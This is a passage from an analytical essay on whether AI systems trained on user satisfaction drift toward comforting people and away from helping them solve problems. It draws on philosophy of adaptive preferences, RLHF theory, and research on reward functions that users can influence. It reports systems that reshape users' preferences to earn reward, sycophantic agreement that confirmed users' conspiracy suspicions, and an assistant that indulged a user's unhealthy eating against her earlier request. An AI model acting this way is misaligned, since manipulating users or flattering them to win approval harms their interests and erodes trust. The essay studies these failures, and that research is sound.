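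The researchers measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather to find out whether people had stopped minding unusual temperatures. Mood was still worse in unusual cold or humid heat after five to ten years of exposure. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore said in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*. If warming continues along a high-emissions path, people's shifting sense of normal weather would make 26% of years this century seem cooler than expected. The study covers only ordinary temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. Tweeting about the cold is also very different from trying to do anything about it.

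In the weather result, people's mood suffered even though the temperatures had stopped surprising them, which fits poorly with the idea that explanation ends distress. Wilson and Gilbert similarly say that a very loud noise may hold attention however familiar it is. Cold, pain and unpaid bills probably do the same, so a chatbot's explanations may relieve the distress they cause less than the distress caused by an insult.

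On this evidence, job loss, disability, poverty and irregular noise keep hurting people and would keep giving them a reason to act. These are also the harms for which relief from an AI could add most to the adjustment people make on their own. People are more likely to stop talking about a slow change that affects their whole neighbourhood, even while it still hurts them and without a chatbot's help. The worker's problem is one of the lasting harms, although her friends may hear less about it in the second year than in the first.

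### Getting used to the comfort

People may also adapt to the relief, and the discomfort should then return. *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions* treats this adaptation as an obstacle to lasting benefits from online happiness programmes. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) found that people's moment-to-moment happiness during a learning task depended on how an outcome compared with the odds they had learned, not on how the size of the reward compared with what they expected. Someone whose chatbot is kind every night soon learns to expect it, so the kindness might lift their mood less. But comfort after a humiliating day is very different from a reward in a laboratory task.

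Relief that wears off delays repair instead of preventing it. If 30% relief loses half its strength every six months, the worker whose discomfort stays at 10 without help acts after about three and a half months, when the relief falls below 20% and her discomfort passes 8 again. By then she has borne about 26 units, and the fix adds 40, for a total of 66, compared with 84 over a year of relief that never fades.

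The formula from Dubey and colleagues gives a less hopeful answer. If an agent is on an empty square, with $w_2 = 1$ and enough constant comfort to outweigh its disappointment, its internal reward shrinks to about 1% of the initial level as it comes to expect the comfort. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent still stays on the square because it rates that square above the ones it hasn't tried. People, too, may stop enjoying a comfort without regaining the urge to leave.

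Comfort should fade more slowly when it varies. Wilson and Gilbert cite research in which holidays and restaurant meals made people happier than clothes or computer equipment of the same price, and they attribute this to no two meals being alike. A chatbot can respond to each day's events in different words, so its comfort may last longer than that of a relaxation recording the worker has heard fifty times.

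## When people come to want less

A person can stop being upset about something and still want it to change. In her second year, the worker might feel calm about her manager but still accept a decent one as soon as the firm offered. If she had an adaptive preference, what she wants would have changed to fit her poor options, and she would be less motivated to fix the problem even on evenings when nothing comforts her.

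The usual example of people coming to want less is the fable of the fox and the grapes. In La Fontaine's version, which heads a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) by the social theorist Jon Elster, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them and declares them too green. Elster uses the story against utilitarians who judge outcomes by how far people get what they want. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them. The preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes* adds that if wants could adapt indefinitely, every course of action would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them would give no guidance.

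In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but content because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. He asks whether anyone can believe that this person is doing well. Sen thinks that people society treats badly often lack the courage to want what luckier people want "with easy confidence". He considers happiness valuable, but not the only thing that matters.

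### Three changes behind one answer

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work, knows nobody there, and starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening. After a month he rates his social life 3 out of 10 and says he would like a few close friends. A year later he still sees nobody outside work, but he now rates his social life an 8. When an interviewer brings up friends, he sincerely says that human friends aren't worth the trouble.

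At least three changes could have produced the 8. The man may still want company but find being alone less painful. Sen sees nothing puzzling in a person valuing something and learning to be happy without it. Or the man may no longer want friends. Or he may want them but have given up on finding any, in which case his silence about them reflects what Sen calls "an absence of hope, and a fear of inevitable disappointment". Two further questions would help to distinguish these possibilities.

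| What has changed | Would he welcome a close friend who came without effort or risk? | Does he think he could find one? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation hurts less | Yes | Perhaps |
| He wants less | No | Perhaps |
| He has stopped expecting better | Yes | No |

The questions aren't perfect, because a man who is protecting himself from disappointment may also say no to the first one. The changes can also happen one after another. The chatbot makes his evenings easier, he stops trying to meet people, he grows less hopeful, and eventually the desire goes away too.

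We can't tell from his own words either. By "not worth the trouble", he might mean that he no longer wants friends, or he might be estimating how much trouble they are. The fox is wrong to think the grapes are sour, but he would have made no mistake if he had simply stopped wanting them. If the man overestimates how often people would turn him down, better information might make him want friends again.

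An example of Sen's, adapted here, shows how a satisfaction score can mislead even if the man's ranking of the two lives never changes. Let $F$ be a life with friends and $C$ a life with only the chatbot, and let $U_1$ and $U_{12}$ be how satisfying he would find each in month 1 and month 12. It is possible that

$$U_{12}(F) > U_{12}(C) > U_1(F) > U_1(C),$$

with values of, say, 9, 8, 6 and 3. He prefers friends at both times. Yet he is more satisfied alone in month 12 than he would have been with friends in month 1, so anyone who compared the 8 with the 6 would conclude that he no longer lacks anything.

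### What is wrong with wanting less

Philosophers disagree about what makes an adaptive preference bad, and their answers give different verdicts on the man.

Elster finds fault with how the preference formed, whatever its content. He calls preferences autonomous when irrelevant causes haven't shaped them, but admits that this is "a singularly unhelpful explanation". *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) therefore lists some of those causes. People may adapt to, or react against, what is possible, what others do or what they did in the past. In each case, he says, the source of the change lies outside the person. He treats it differently when someone deliberately trains herself to want less. One epigraph to the chapter on the fox is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for serenity to accept what one can't change. According to another, the fox's words would be good Buddhism if they didn't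 rest on an illusion about the grapes.

The man's position differs slightly from the fox's because the city is full of people he could meet. If he joined two clubs, got a cold reception and then decided friendship was overrated, the fable fits him well. If he fell into the habit of spending his evenings with the chatbot, he has adapted to his own past, which is also on Elster's list. But if he had close friends for twenty years before he moved and always found them exhausting, the preference may be entirely his own. He would give the interviewer the same answer in all three cases.

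Some philosophers refine the test by asking whether the cause of a preference works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly keep believing the grapes were sour once he accepted that he believed it only because they were too high. Similarly, someone could point out to the man that he lost interest in having friends during a year in which he had none, and see whether he reconsiders. If he doesn't, that counts somewhat in favor of his preference, though the year may also have changed the standards he uses to judge it.

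Martha Nussbaum starts instead from a list of capabilities, which are things that everyone should be able to do or be. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that, for Nussbaum, people have adaptive preferences when they don't want items on this list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their wants. The list includes affiliation, roughly the ability to live with other people and care about them. A capability is an opportunity, so a man who doesn't want friends still has this one if he could make them. On this account, whether his preference is adaptive depends on whether a year without practice has made him unable to make friends, and on whether unreflective habit explains his choice.

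Robeyns points out that someone may have a capability but believe she lacks it or shouldn't use it. An observer who respects her choice will then mistake it for a free decision. Robeyns cites Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that among 16-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. The man could likewise have every opportunity to make friends but still stay at home because of how people treated him at school.

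Serene Khader thinks that a person can have adaptive preferences without losing autonomy, and that saying deprived people have lost autonomy makes it easier to ignore what they say. Her definition, which Robeyns quotes, has three criteria: the preference conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in conditions that do. The man probably meets the second, since he knew nobody when he arrived. The first depends on whether people can flourish, even at a basic level, without close human relationships. The third depends on what he would have wanted if two good friends had already lived in the city.

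Khader's account seems to handle the case best. It doesn't require anyone to show that the man is irrational or that something has taken over his will. Researchers could also gather evidence on the third condition by comparing him with similar people who had company when they arrived. But the account requires a view of what flourishing is, and many people who build products for the public would rather not take one.

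### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Dale Dorsey argues, with good reason, that adaptive preferences are not a special moral category. Nearly all wants adapt to circumstances. A girl who grows too tall for ballet may come to love basketball, and nobody thinks that love counts for less because she had to give up ballet first. When an adapted preference does look bad, there is usually another explanation, such as that the person is misinformed, has been treated unjustly, or wants something that may harm her. These problems would be just as bad if her preference had never changed. If evenings alone with a chatbot are bad for the man, they would be equally bad for someone who had never wanted anything else.

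Elster concedes part of this, since he treats adaptive preferences as special cases of a wider class of defective desires. Khader's definition also attributes much of the fault to the loss of flourishing. But even if adaptation makes no moral difference, it matters for measurement. When people's wants are stable, even if misinformed, a rising satisfaction score means they are getting more of what they want, but when their wants adapt, the score can rise while they get nothing more.

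A related defence of preference satisfaction is that many supposed adaptive preferences involve no change of preference. A woman who stays with a harsh employer because the alternative is hunger still prefers a good job to either. A good job would satisfy her preferences better, so a theory that aims to satisfy preferences already favours giving her one. This is a good reply in her case, but it works in the man's only if he would welcome the friend who came without effort.

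Rosa Terlazzo argues that a preference can be bad to acquire but good to satisfy once acquired. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year with friends would have been worth 10 to the man if he had kept wanting them. Now a year with the chatbot is worth 7 to him, and a year with friends would be worth only 4. Acquiring the preference left him 3 a year worse off, but replacing the chatbot with friends now would leave him another 3 a year worse off.

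On these numbers, giving a lonely newcomer the chatbot was a mistake, but switching it off tomorrow would still be unkind. Much depends on whether he can regain his old liking for company. If a few awkward months of meeting people would restore it, at a one-time loss of 5, he would gain 3 a year and come out ahead after 20 months. Terlazzo's point is therefore a reason not to override what he wants now, but it is compatible with helping him to want friends again.

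### When the label silences people

Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objects to using the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Many of them say that their lives go well. Someone convinced that disability is bad for people can answer that they have merely adapted, and no amount of their testimony could then change his mind. In another paper, Barnes (2009) presents the dispute as whether disability is a "negative difference-maker" or simply another way of being different. A critic who calls the testimony adaptive has already assumed an answer to that question, which the testimony was meant to help settle.

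According to the Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025), Barnes holds that disability doesn't by itself make a life worse, but that barriers and stigma make disabled people more likely to live worse lives. Peter Singer has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse. The panel surveys that found lasting drops in well-being after disability can't show which view is right, because Barnes would also expect such drops and would blame the barriers for them.

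Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, replies that the theories aren't to blame, because neither the accounts based on autonomy nor those based on well-being support a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes two charges made under the same label. A preference may be a poor guide to a person's own interests or to what a just policy would be, and only the first involves irrationality. Suppose a wheelchair user has stopped wanting to travel by train because her local station has no lift. It may be sensible for her to spend her weekends on other things, but the railway can't use her contentment as a reason not to build a lift.

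Both replies apply to the man. People who have always found company tiring may say exactly what he says, and an interviewer who assumes everyone needs friends would learn nothing from them. Khader warns of three mistakes outsiders make in diagnosing adaptive preferences, and each is easy to make here. They mistake an outside obstacle for a state of mind (perhaps he works nights and can't afford to go out), overlook a trade-off (perhaps he is saving to bring his family over), or fail to recognise a good life unlike their own. Robeyns also quotes David Clark's conclusion that the available evidence in development studies gives only "limited support" to the argument from adaptation. So adaptive preferences do occur, but nobody should assume that a contented person in poor circumstances has one.

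### Measuring success by satisfaction

Sen (2002) warned in *Health*, a BMJ editorial, that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading". *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* points out that wealthier people in India tend to report more illness than poorer people, although life expectancy and death rates show that the poor are sicker. A health ministry that used self-reports alone to decide where to put clinics would choose the wrong districts.

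It is less clear that adaptation causes the gap. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests of the same people and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many of these people may not have known they were ill. Poor people may expect less of their health, or they may see doctors less often.

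Satisfaction with an AI product raises the same difficulty. Sen accepts that what people want is evidence of what they value, and the man's 8 is evidence too. He is probably suffering less than he was at 3, which is worth something in any case. But any of the three changes could explain the 8, and so could his having found a life that suits him. To learn which had happened, a company would have to ask him what he would welcome and what he expects, as well as how he feels. It could also count how many people he talks to in a week. A low count wouldn't prove anything was wrong, for the reasons Barnes gives, but it would be a reason to ask him more.

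The company would also need to have asked the man what he wanted before he started using the assistant. In month 1 he said he wanted a few close friends. If the company first surveys him in month 12, it will record a satisfied customer who doesn't care for companionship, and it won't know that he once did.

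## What training on user satisfaction rewards

The third premise is that systems built to satisfy users drift towards relief. A company that first surveyed the lonely man in month 12 would misread him. If it trained its chatbot on answers like his, it would also teach the chatbot to produce more customers like him. Some notation shows how this drift could happen without anyone intending it.

Write a person's satisfaction as $U(w, p)$, where $w$ is the state of the world and $p$ is her preferences and feelings. Suppose an assistant changes the world from $w$ to $w'$ and the person from $p$ to $p'$. Her gain in satisfaction is then $G_w + G_p$, with

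$$G_w = U(w', p) - U(w, p), \qquad G_p = U(w', p') - U(w', p).$$

Repair raises $G_w$, which is what she gains from a better world, judged as she would have judged it at the start. Relief raises $G_p$, which is what she gains by judging the same world more kindly. The man's rating of his social life rose from 3 to 8 entirely through $G_p$, since he had a chatbot and no friends on both dates.

A system trained only on total user satisfaction has no reason to prefer solving a problem to making it easier to bear, so it will tend towards whichever raises satisfaction more easily. An assistant can't pay anyone's wages, but it can write a kind paragraph in seconds. Making a problem easier to bear (a gain in $G_p$) isn't a fault in itself, and it may be all an assistant can do when someone is bereaved or frightened by a false alarm.

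In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano drew an early version of this contrast, between being secure and feeling secure. In the comments, he imagines AI systems that do whatever they predict people will find acceptable on video, so the videos still look fine even after things have gone badly wrong. Carl Shulman replied that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse such manipulation, and Christiano thinks people will more likely than not avoid catastrophe. Ordinary relief is a much milder case, but it may be harder to notice because nobody has faked anything and the user really does feel better.

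### How ratings shape replies

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, historically mainly with human feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's replies, and developers train a second model, the "preference model", to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that the preference model scores its replies highly.

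To learn from comparisons, researchers need a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common one, in which people usually pick the option that satisfies them more but sometimes slip. For two replies $A$ and $B$, it gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[U(A) - U(B)]}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer slips. The formula uses only how satisfying each reply is, so it treats a point of comfort and a point of practical help alike.

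The timing of ratings also favours comforting replies, because people judge a reply soon after reading it, when they already feel any relief it provides. Solving the problem may take weeks and happens elsewhere, such as at a bank or a tribunal, where the developer records nothing. A reply that helps solve the problem can therefore be rated only on how useful it looks. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data captures short-term preferences, and that users who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to report it.

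### An invented example: unpaid wages

The numbers in this example are invented. A cook's former employer owes her three weeks' wages and has stopped answering her messages. She tells an assistant about it. The assistant could comfort her by saying that anyone would be upset and that she has done well to get through the month. Users in her position rate that reply 4.6 out of 5 on average. The assistant could instead ask for her dates and hours, draft a legal claim and tell her to file it by Friday. Users rate that reply 4.1 on average, because it is useful but leaves them with an unpleasant job to do.

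Training reinforces the soothing reply, which wins about 62% of comparisons if $\beta = 1$ and the ratings stand for satisfaction. Even a small lead in score can be enough to nearly eliminate demanding replies. Researchers often imitate training by generating several replies and keeping the one that the preference model scores highest. Suppose they generate eight replies, and each is equally likely to be soothing or demanding. A demanding reply is kept only if all eight are demanding, which is a 1 in 256 chance. The chance would be the same if the preference model scored the two kinds only 0.05 apart.

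Suppose the developer contacts these users eight weeks later and asks them to rate the conversation again. Those who have recovered their wages give it 4.8, and those who haven't give it 3.0.

| | Soothing reply | Reply with a draft claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating that night | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Users paid within eight weeks | 10% | 50% |
| Average rating after eight weeks | 3.18 | 3.90 |

The draft claim now leads by 0.72 on the later rating. If that rating makes up a share $k$ of the total score, the soothing reply's overall lead is $0.5(1-k) - 0.72k$. For the draft claim to score higher overall, the developer would have to give the later rating more than about 41% of the weight.

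Even a rating taken eight weeks later might not work. Suppose the soothed users who were never paid have stopped minding, and rate the conversation 4.0 instead of 3.0. The soothing reply then averages 4.08 after eight weeks and scores higher on both dates. The later rating still measures $U(w,p)$, and $p$ has had eight more weeks to change. The developer would do better to ask about $w$, by asking whether the employer has paid. It would also have to follow up with people who don't answer, because if only users who got their money reply, both versions score 4.8.

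### When the system can change the person who judges it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem formally. Researchers usually describe a decision-making AI with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written $\theta$, which cover anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. This is close to $p$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the rule for change becomes

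$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so that an action $a_t$ can alter the person as well as the state of the world, $s_t$.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well, and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfied her more than constantly encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore goes along with her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

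If the system could change a person in different ways, and no course of action is best by the standards of every resulting version of that person, someone has to decide which version's standards to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide.

| Definition of alignment | What the system aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | A high score at each moment from the person as she is then | It pays to make her easier to please |
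| Final reward | A high score for the whole history from the person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | A high score for the whole history from the person at the start | It can lock in her old views or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | A high score from the person she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her judgement improve, and can still influence her badly |
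| Constrained real-time reward | A high score at each moment, provided she changes just as she would have without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | A high score for the next step alone | Some unwanted influence works in one step, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A high score from one judgement that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still move her away from it |
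| ParetoUD | An outcome that every version of her likes at least as much as having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Real-time reward can fail by rewarding a system for changing a person's preferences. Suppose a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man who would now score them at −100. Seeing them turns him into someone who scores each further one at +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will show them. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the person's long-run average score can be sufficiently higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss.

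Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't remove this temptation. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy. ParetoUD avoids harming any version of the person, but any one version can veto the help.

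Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF, the ordinary way to train chatbots, to final reward, because people judge replies after reading them. They also list it under myopic reward. A short planning horizon makes it harder for a system to learn to change what someone wants over months. But it does little to keep the system from learning to provide relief, since a single reply can make someone feel better and earn a good rating for it.

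The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people can help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of which wants count.

### Aiming at something other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the basic target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score discards those reasons. The cook's 4.6 doesn't show whether she only wanted comfort that night or had given up on the money. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so it doesn't rule out a system that satisfies her by lowering her hopes.

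They would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role and that stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. An adviser at a legal clinic who consoled the cook but let a filing deadline pass would have done the job badly, even if she rated the visit highly. The right amount of comfort would vary with the role. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, a difference that could vanish if developers pooled both groups' preferences.

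Role standards also have a practical advantage. A grader can assess a reply on the day the assistant writes it by checking whether it mentions the deadline, instead of waiting eight weeks to see the result. But a user can read about the deadline and still not file, so this check measures only the attempt at repair.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the assumption that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and propose to govern the change. In their model the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs evolve together. The system tries to improve her well-being within five limits:

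- *Inner coherence:* her immediate wants, goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much.
- *Reflective endorsement:* she should approve of how things went when she looks back.
- *Bounded influence:* her preferences shouldn't shift too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity:* her factual errors shouldn't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

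Soothing could satisfy several of these. If the cook stops caring about her wages, her wish for comfort no longer conflicts with a goal, and like Alice, she may later approve of the change. Bounded influence is the most likely to catch the change, and empowerment might too, because missing a deadline removes one of her options. The proposal leaves it to later work to decide how large the limits should be, how to measure a shift and which baseline to use. The baseline could decide the cook's case, because if it is a kind friend who would also have told her to let it go, the assistant could be allowed to say the same.

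### How users rated disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues have the most direct evidence from a deployed model. They used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

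The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was smaller than average where users appeared to have made value judgements or taken actions that weren't truly their own. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

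This resembles the wages example in that ratings were high at first and lower later. But the researchers identified many of the later cases by expressions of regret, and a user who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is unlikely to click thumbs up. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical of its users.

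The study doesn't compare relief with repair either. Its category for distorted actions includes conversations in which Claude wrote job applications and legal documents, so the cook's draft claim might have counted. The high ratings in that category suggest that people like having an assistant do practical work for them, which is evidence against the third premise. Flattering agreement, the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs, seems closer to relief, but it often isn't calming. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Experiments on flattery and people's willingness to make amends, discussed later, are a better test of whether such agreement discourages repair.

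A separate experiment tested a standard preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers chose 360 artificial prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Training with this preference model would therefore not have produced the drift that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it would not have corrected an existing problem either. The prompts weren't realistic, though, and the automated grader was noisy.

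Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Drift towards whatever users like could have caused this, but so could a change in who leaves ratings or in what people are willing to discuss. Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If ratings were all that mattered, we would expect the opposite from the third premise.

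### Requests that comfort can't satisfy

Most requests are practical, as the earlier counts of chatbot use showed, and leave little room for answers that only make a problem easier to bear. About 40% of the conversations in Anthropic's December 2025 sample concerned software development. A programmer whose code crashes can run the corrected version at once and see whether it works before the conversation ends. She would probably give a working fix a high rating and a sympathetic paragraph about the crash a low one, so for requests like hers, training on satisfaction rewards solving the problem.

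The cook may also fare better than the example suggests. An assistant could offer two sentences of sympathy and then draft the claim. If users gave that reply 4.7, training would favour it over the other two. Comfort and practical help conflict only when the help makes the reply less comforting, perhaps because a list of tasks feels cold to someone upset at midnight. Someone who comes back for a sixth evening about the same unpaid wages might also lose patience and start to rate soothing replies lower, and those ratings could reach the training data too.

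The third premise is therefore weak as a claim about everything assistants do. It is more plausible for personal problems where the solution is slow, unpleasant and invisible to the developer, such as the worker's trouble with her manager.

### Rewarding what happens later

According to Sharma and colleagues, training now often goes beyond ratings to include synthetic data generated from specifications or constitutions, which describe how a model should behave. Developers can use such a document to direct a model to consider a user's long-term interests, even if no user ever rates it for doing so. This is partly what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, although they want everyone with a stake in the standards for a model's behavior to negotiate them. A later section covers how the published rules treat comfort.

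Another approach is to reward results over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored this for its recommendations, partly to avoid clickbait, which gets the next click but reduces trust later. It works if the harm eventually lowers the score, as it does when disappointed viewers stop clicking. But a cook who has accepted losing the money may keep giving high ratings, and a longer horizon could even increase the reward for changing her.

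Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users across many conversations. Sharma and colleagues propose preference training that accounts for long-term outcomes, occasional check-ins with users, and preference models that reward empowerment directly. These are suggestions for future work, and some would reduce users' privacy. For example, to learn whether the cook got her wages, a company would have to keep a record of her problem, contact her weeks later and ask about her money.

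This assumes the developer wants its users to do well. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence would be hard to get right even then, and real companies also face economic incentives that often conflict with users' well-being.

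## Products that earn from attention

Some companies earn more when a customer's problem lasts. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention stays scarce even when information is free. A company can sell people's attention to advertisers, or it can charge a monthly fee that people pay only while they keep coming back. Either way, it earns from a recurring need and can lose customers by solving their problem, as a dating app does when it finds them lasting partners.

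Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lonely man's companion chatbot costs 10 dollars a month and that he cancels once he has friends. If his chance of making friends in any month is 10%, he will pay for 10 months on average, or 100 dollars. If the chance is 5%, he will pay an average of 200 dollars. If the company's staff test two versions of the app and keep the one with fewer cancellations, they will tend to pick the one that makes him less likely to find friends, even if nobody there wants him to be lonely.

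This incentive is strongest when a product serves a single need and its users can't easily tell whether it is helping. If they can tell, they will switch to a competitor's better product. Reputation also weakens the incentive. Suppose nobody recommends the slower version of the companion app, but half the men who find friends while using the faster one each bring in a new customer, and those customers do the same. The faster version then also earns 200 dollars for every original customer. Payment by result weakens the incentive more, since a lawyer who takes a share of the cook's recovered wages earns nothing by consoling her. A company that meets many needs loses little by solving one. If an assistant helps the cook get her wages back, she may bring it her tax return next.

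Advertising is attractive to companies partly because users put up with it. In an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, *Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding 82% of ads increased time on the platform by only 6%. The researchers argue that people are more sensitive to monetary prices than to the number of ads they see.

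### Impulsive and considered preferences

*Engagement* is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. Companies often take it as evidence of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company can misjudge users this way even if it cares only about their happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps eating them, although the guest would prefer that the host move the bowl away.

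In their model, a user looks at posts or videos one at a time. She has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the researchers treat the considered side's preferences as her real ones. Three things can happen with each item:

- While she is still interested, an item is worth $v$ on average to her considered side. Doing something else with the time would be worth $W$.
- After each item, she stays interested with probability $q$. Otherwise she is done, and further items are worth nothing to her.
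- With probability $p$, the item appeals to her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one whether or not she is done.

The expected number of items in a visit, $T$, and the expected net worth of the visit to her, $S$, are then

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first part of each formula covers the time she wants to spend. The second covers the time she stays on impulse, when each item gives her nothing and leaves her worse off by $W$. If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses the invented values $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

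| Chance that an item hooks her ($p$) | Items per visit | Net worth of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

As the company makes its content harder to put down, visits get 50% longer and their value to the user falls to zero. Then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ changes, the value of $p$ that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero net value. But visits can also get longer because the content holds her considered interest for longer. With $q$ at about 93.3% and $p$ at zero, she would also have looked at 15 items, and the visit would have had a value of 7.5 to her. The company can't distinguish these cases by the length of her visits.

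The model fits lost time better than relief. It assumes that the user correctly estimates what a visit is worth to her and leaves when it isn't worthwhile. Someone whose chatbot comforts him may get that estimate wrong. Suppose the lonely man's evenings with other people would be worth 2 for the time each item takes, but after a year of comfort from the chatbot he thinks they would be worth only 1. Even with $p$ at zero, so that no impulse keeps him there, he believes each visit leaves him 5 better off when it actually leaves him 5 worse off.

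### What engagement ranking selects

Twitter's feed was not soothing, which is evidence against the idea that companies that sell attention drift towards relief. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet.

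Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets made them angrier, by 0.27, and a little sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected users to feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings for what brings people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

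So a company can hold attention by upsetting people, which counts against the third premise if it is meant to cover every product that earns from attention. Angry political posts might move some readers to act, though the audit didn't measure that.

When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the top ten contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side had dropped out of the top ten. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the results might differ in a real feed. Still, asking people what they want seems more likely to produce a comfortable feed than counting their clicks.

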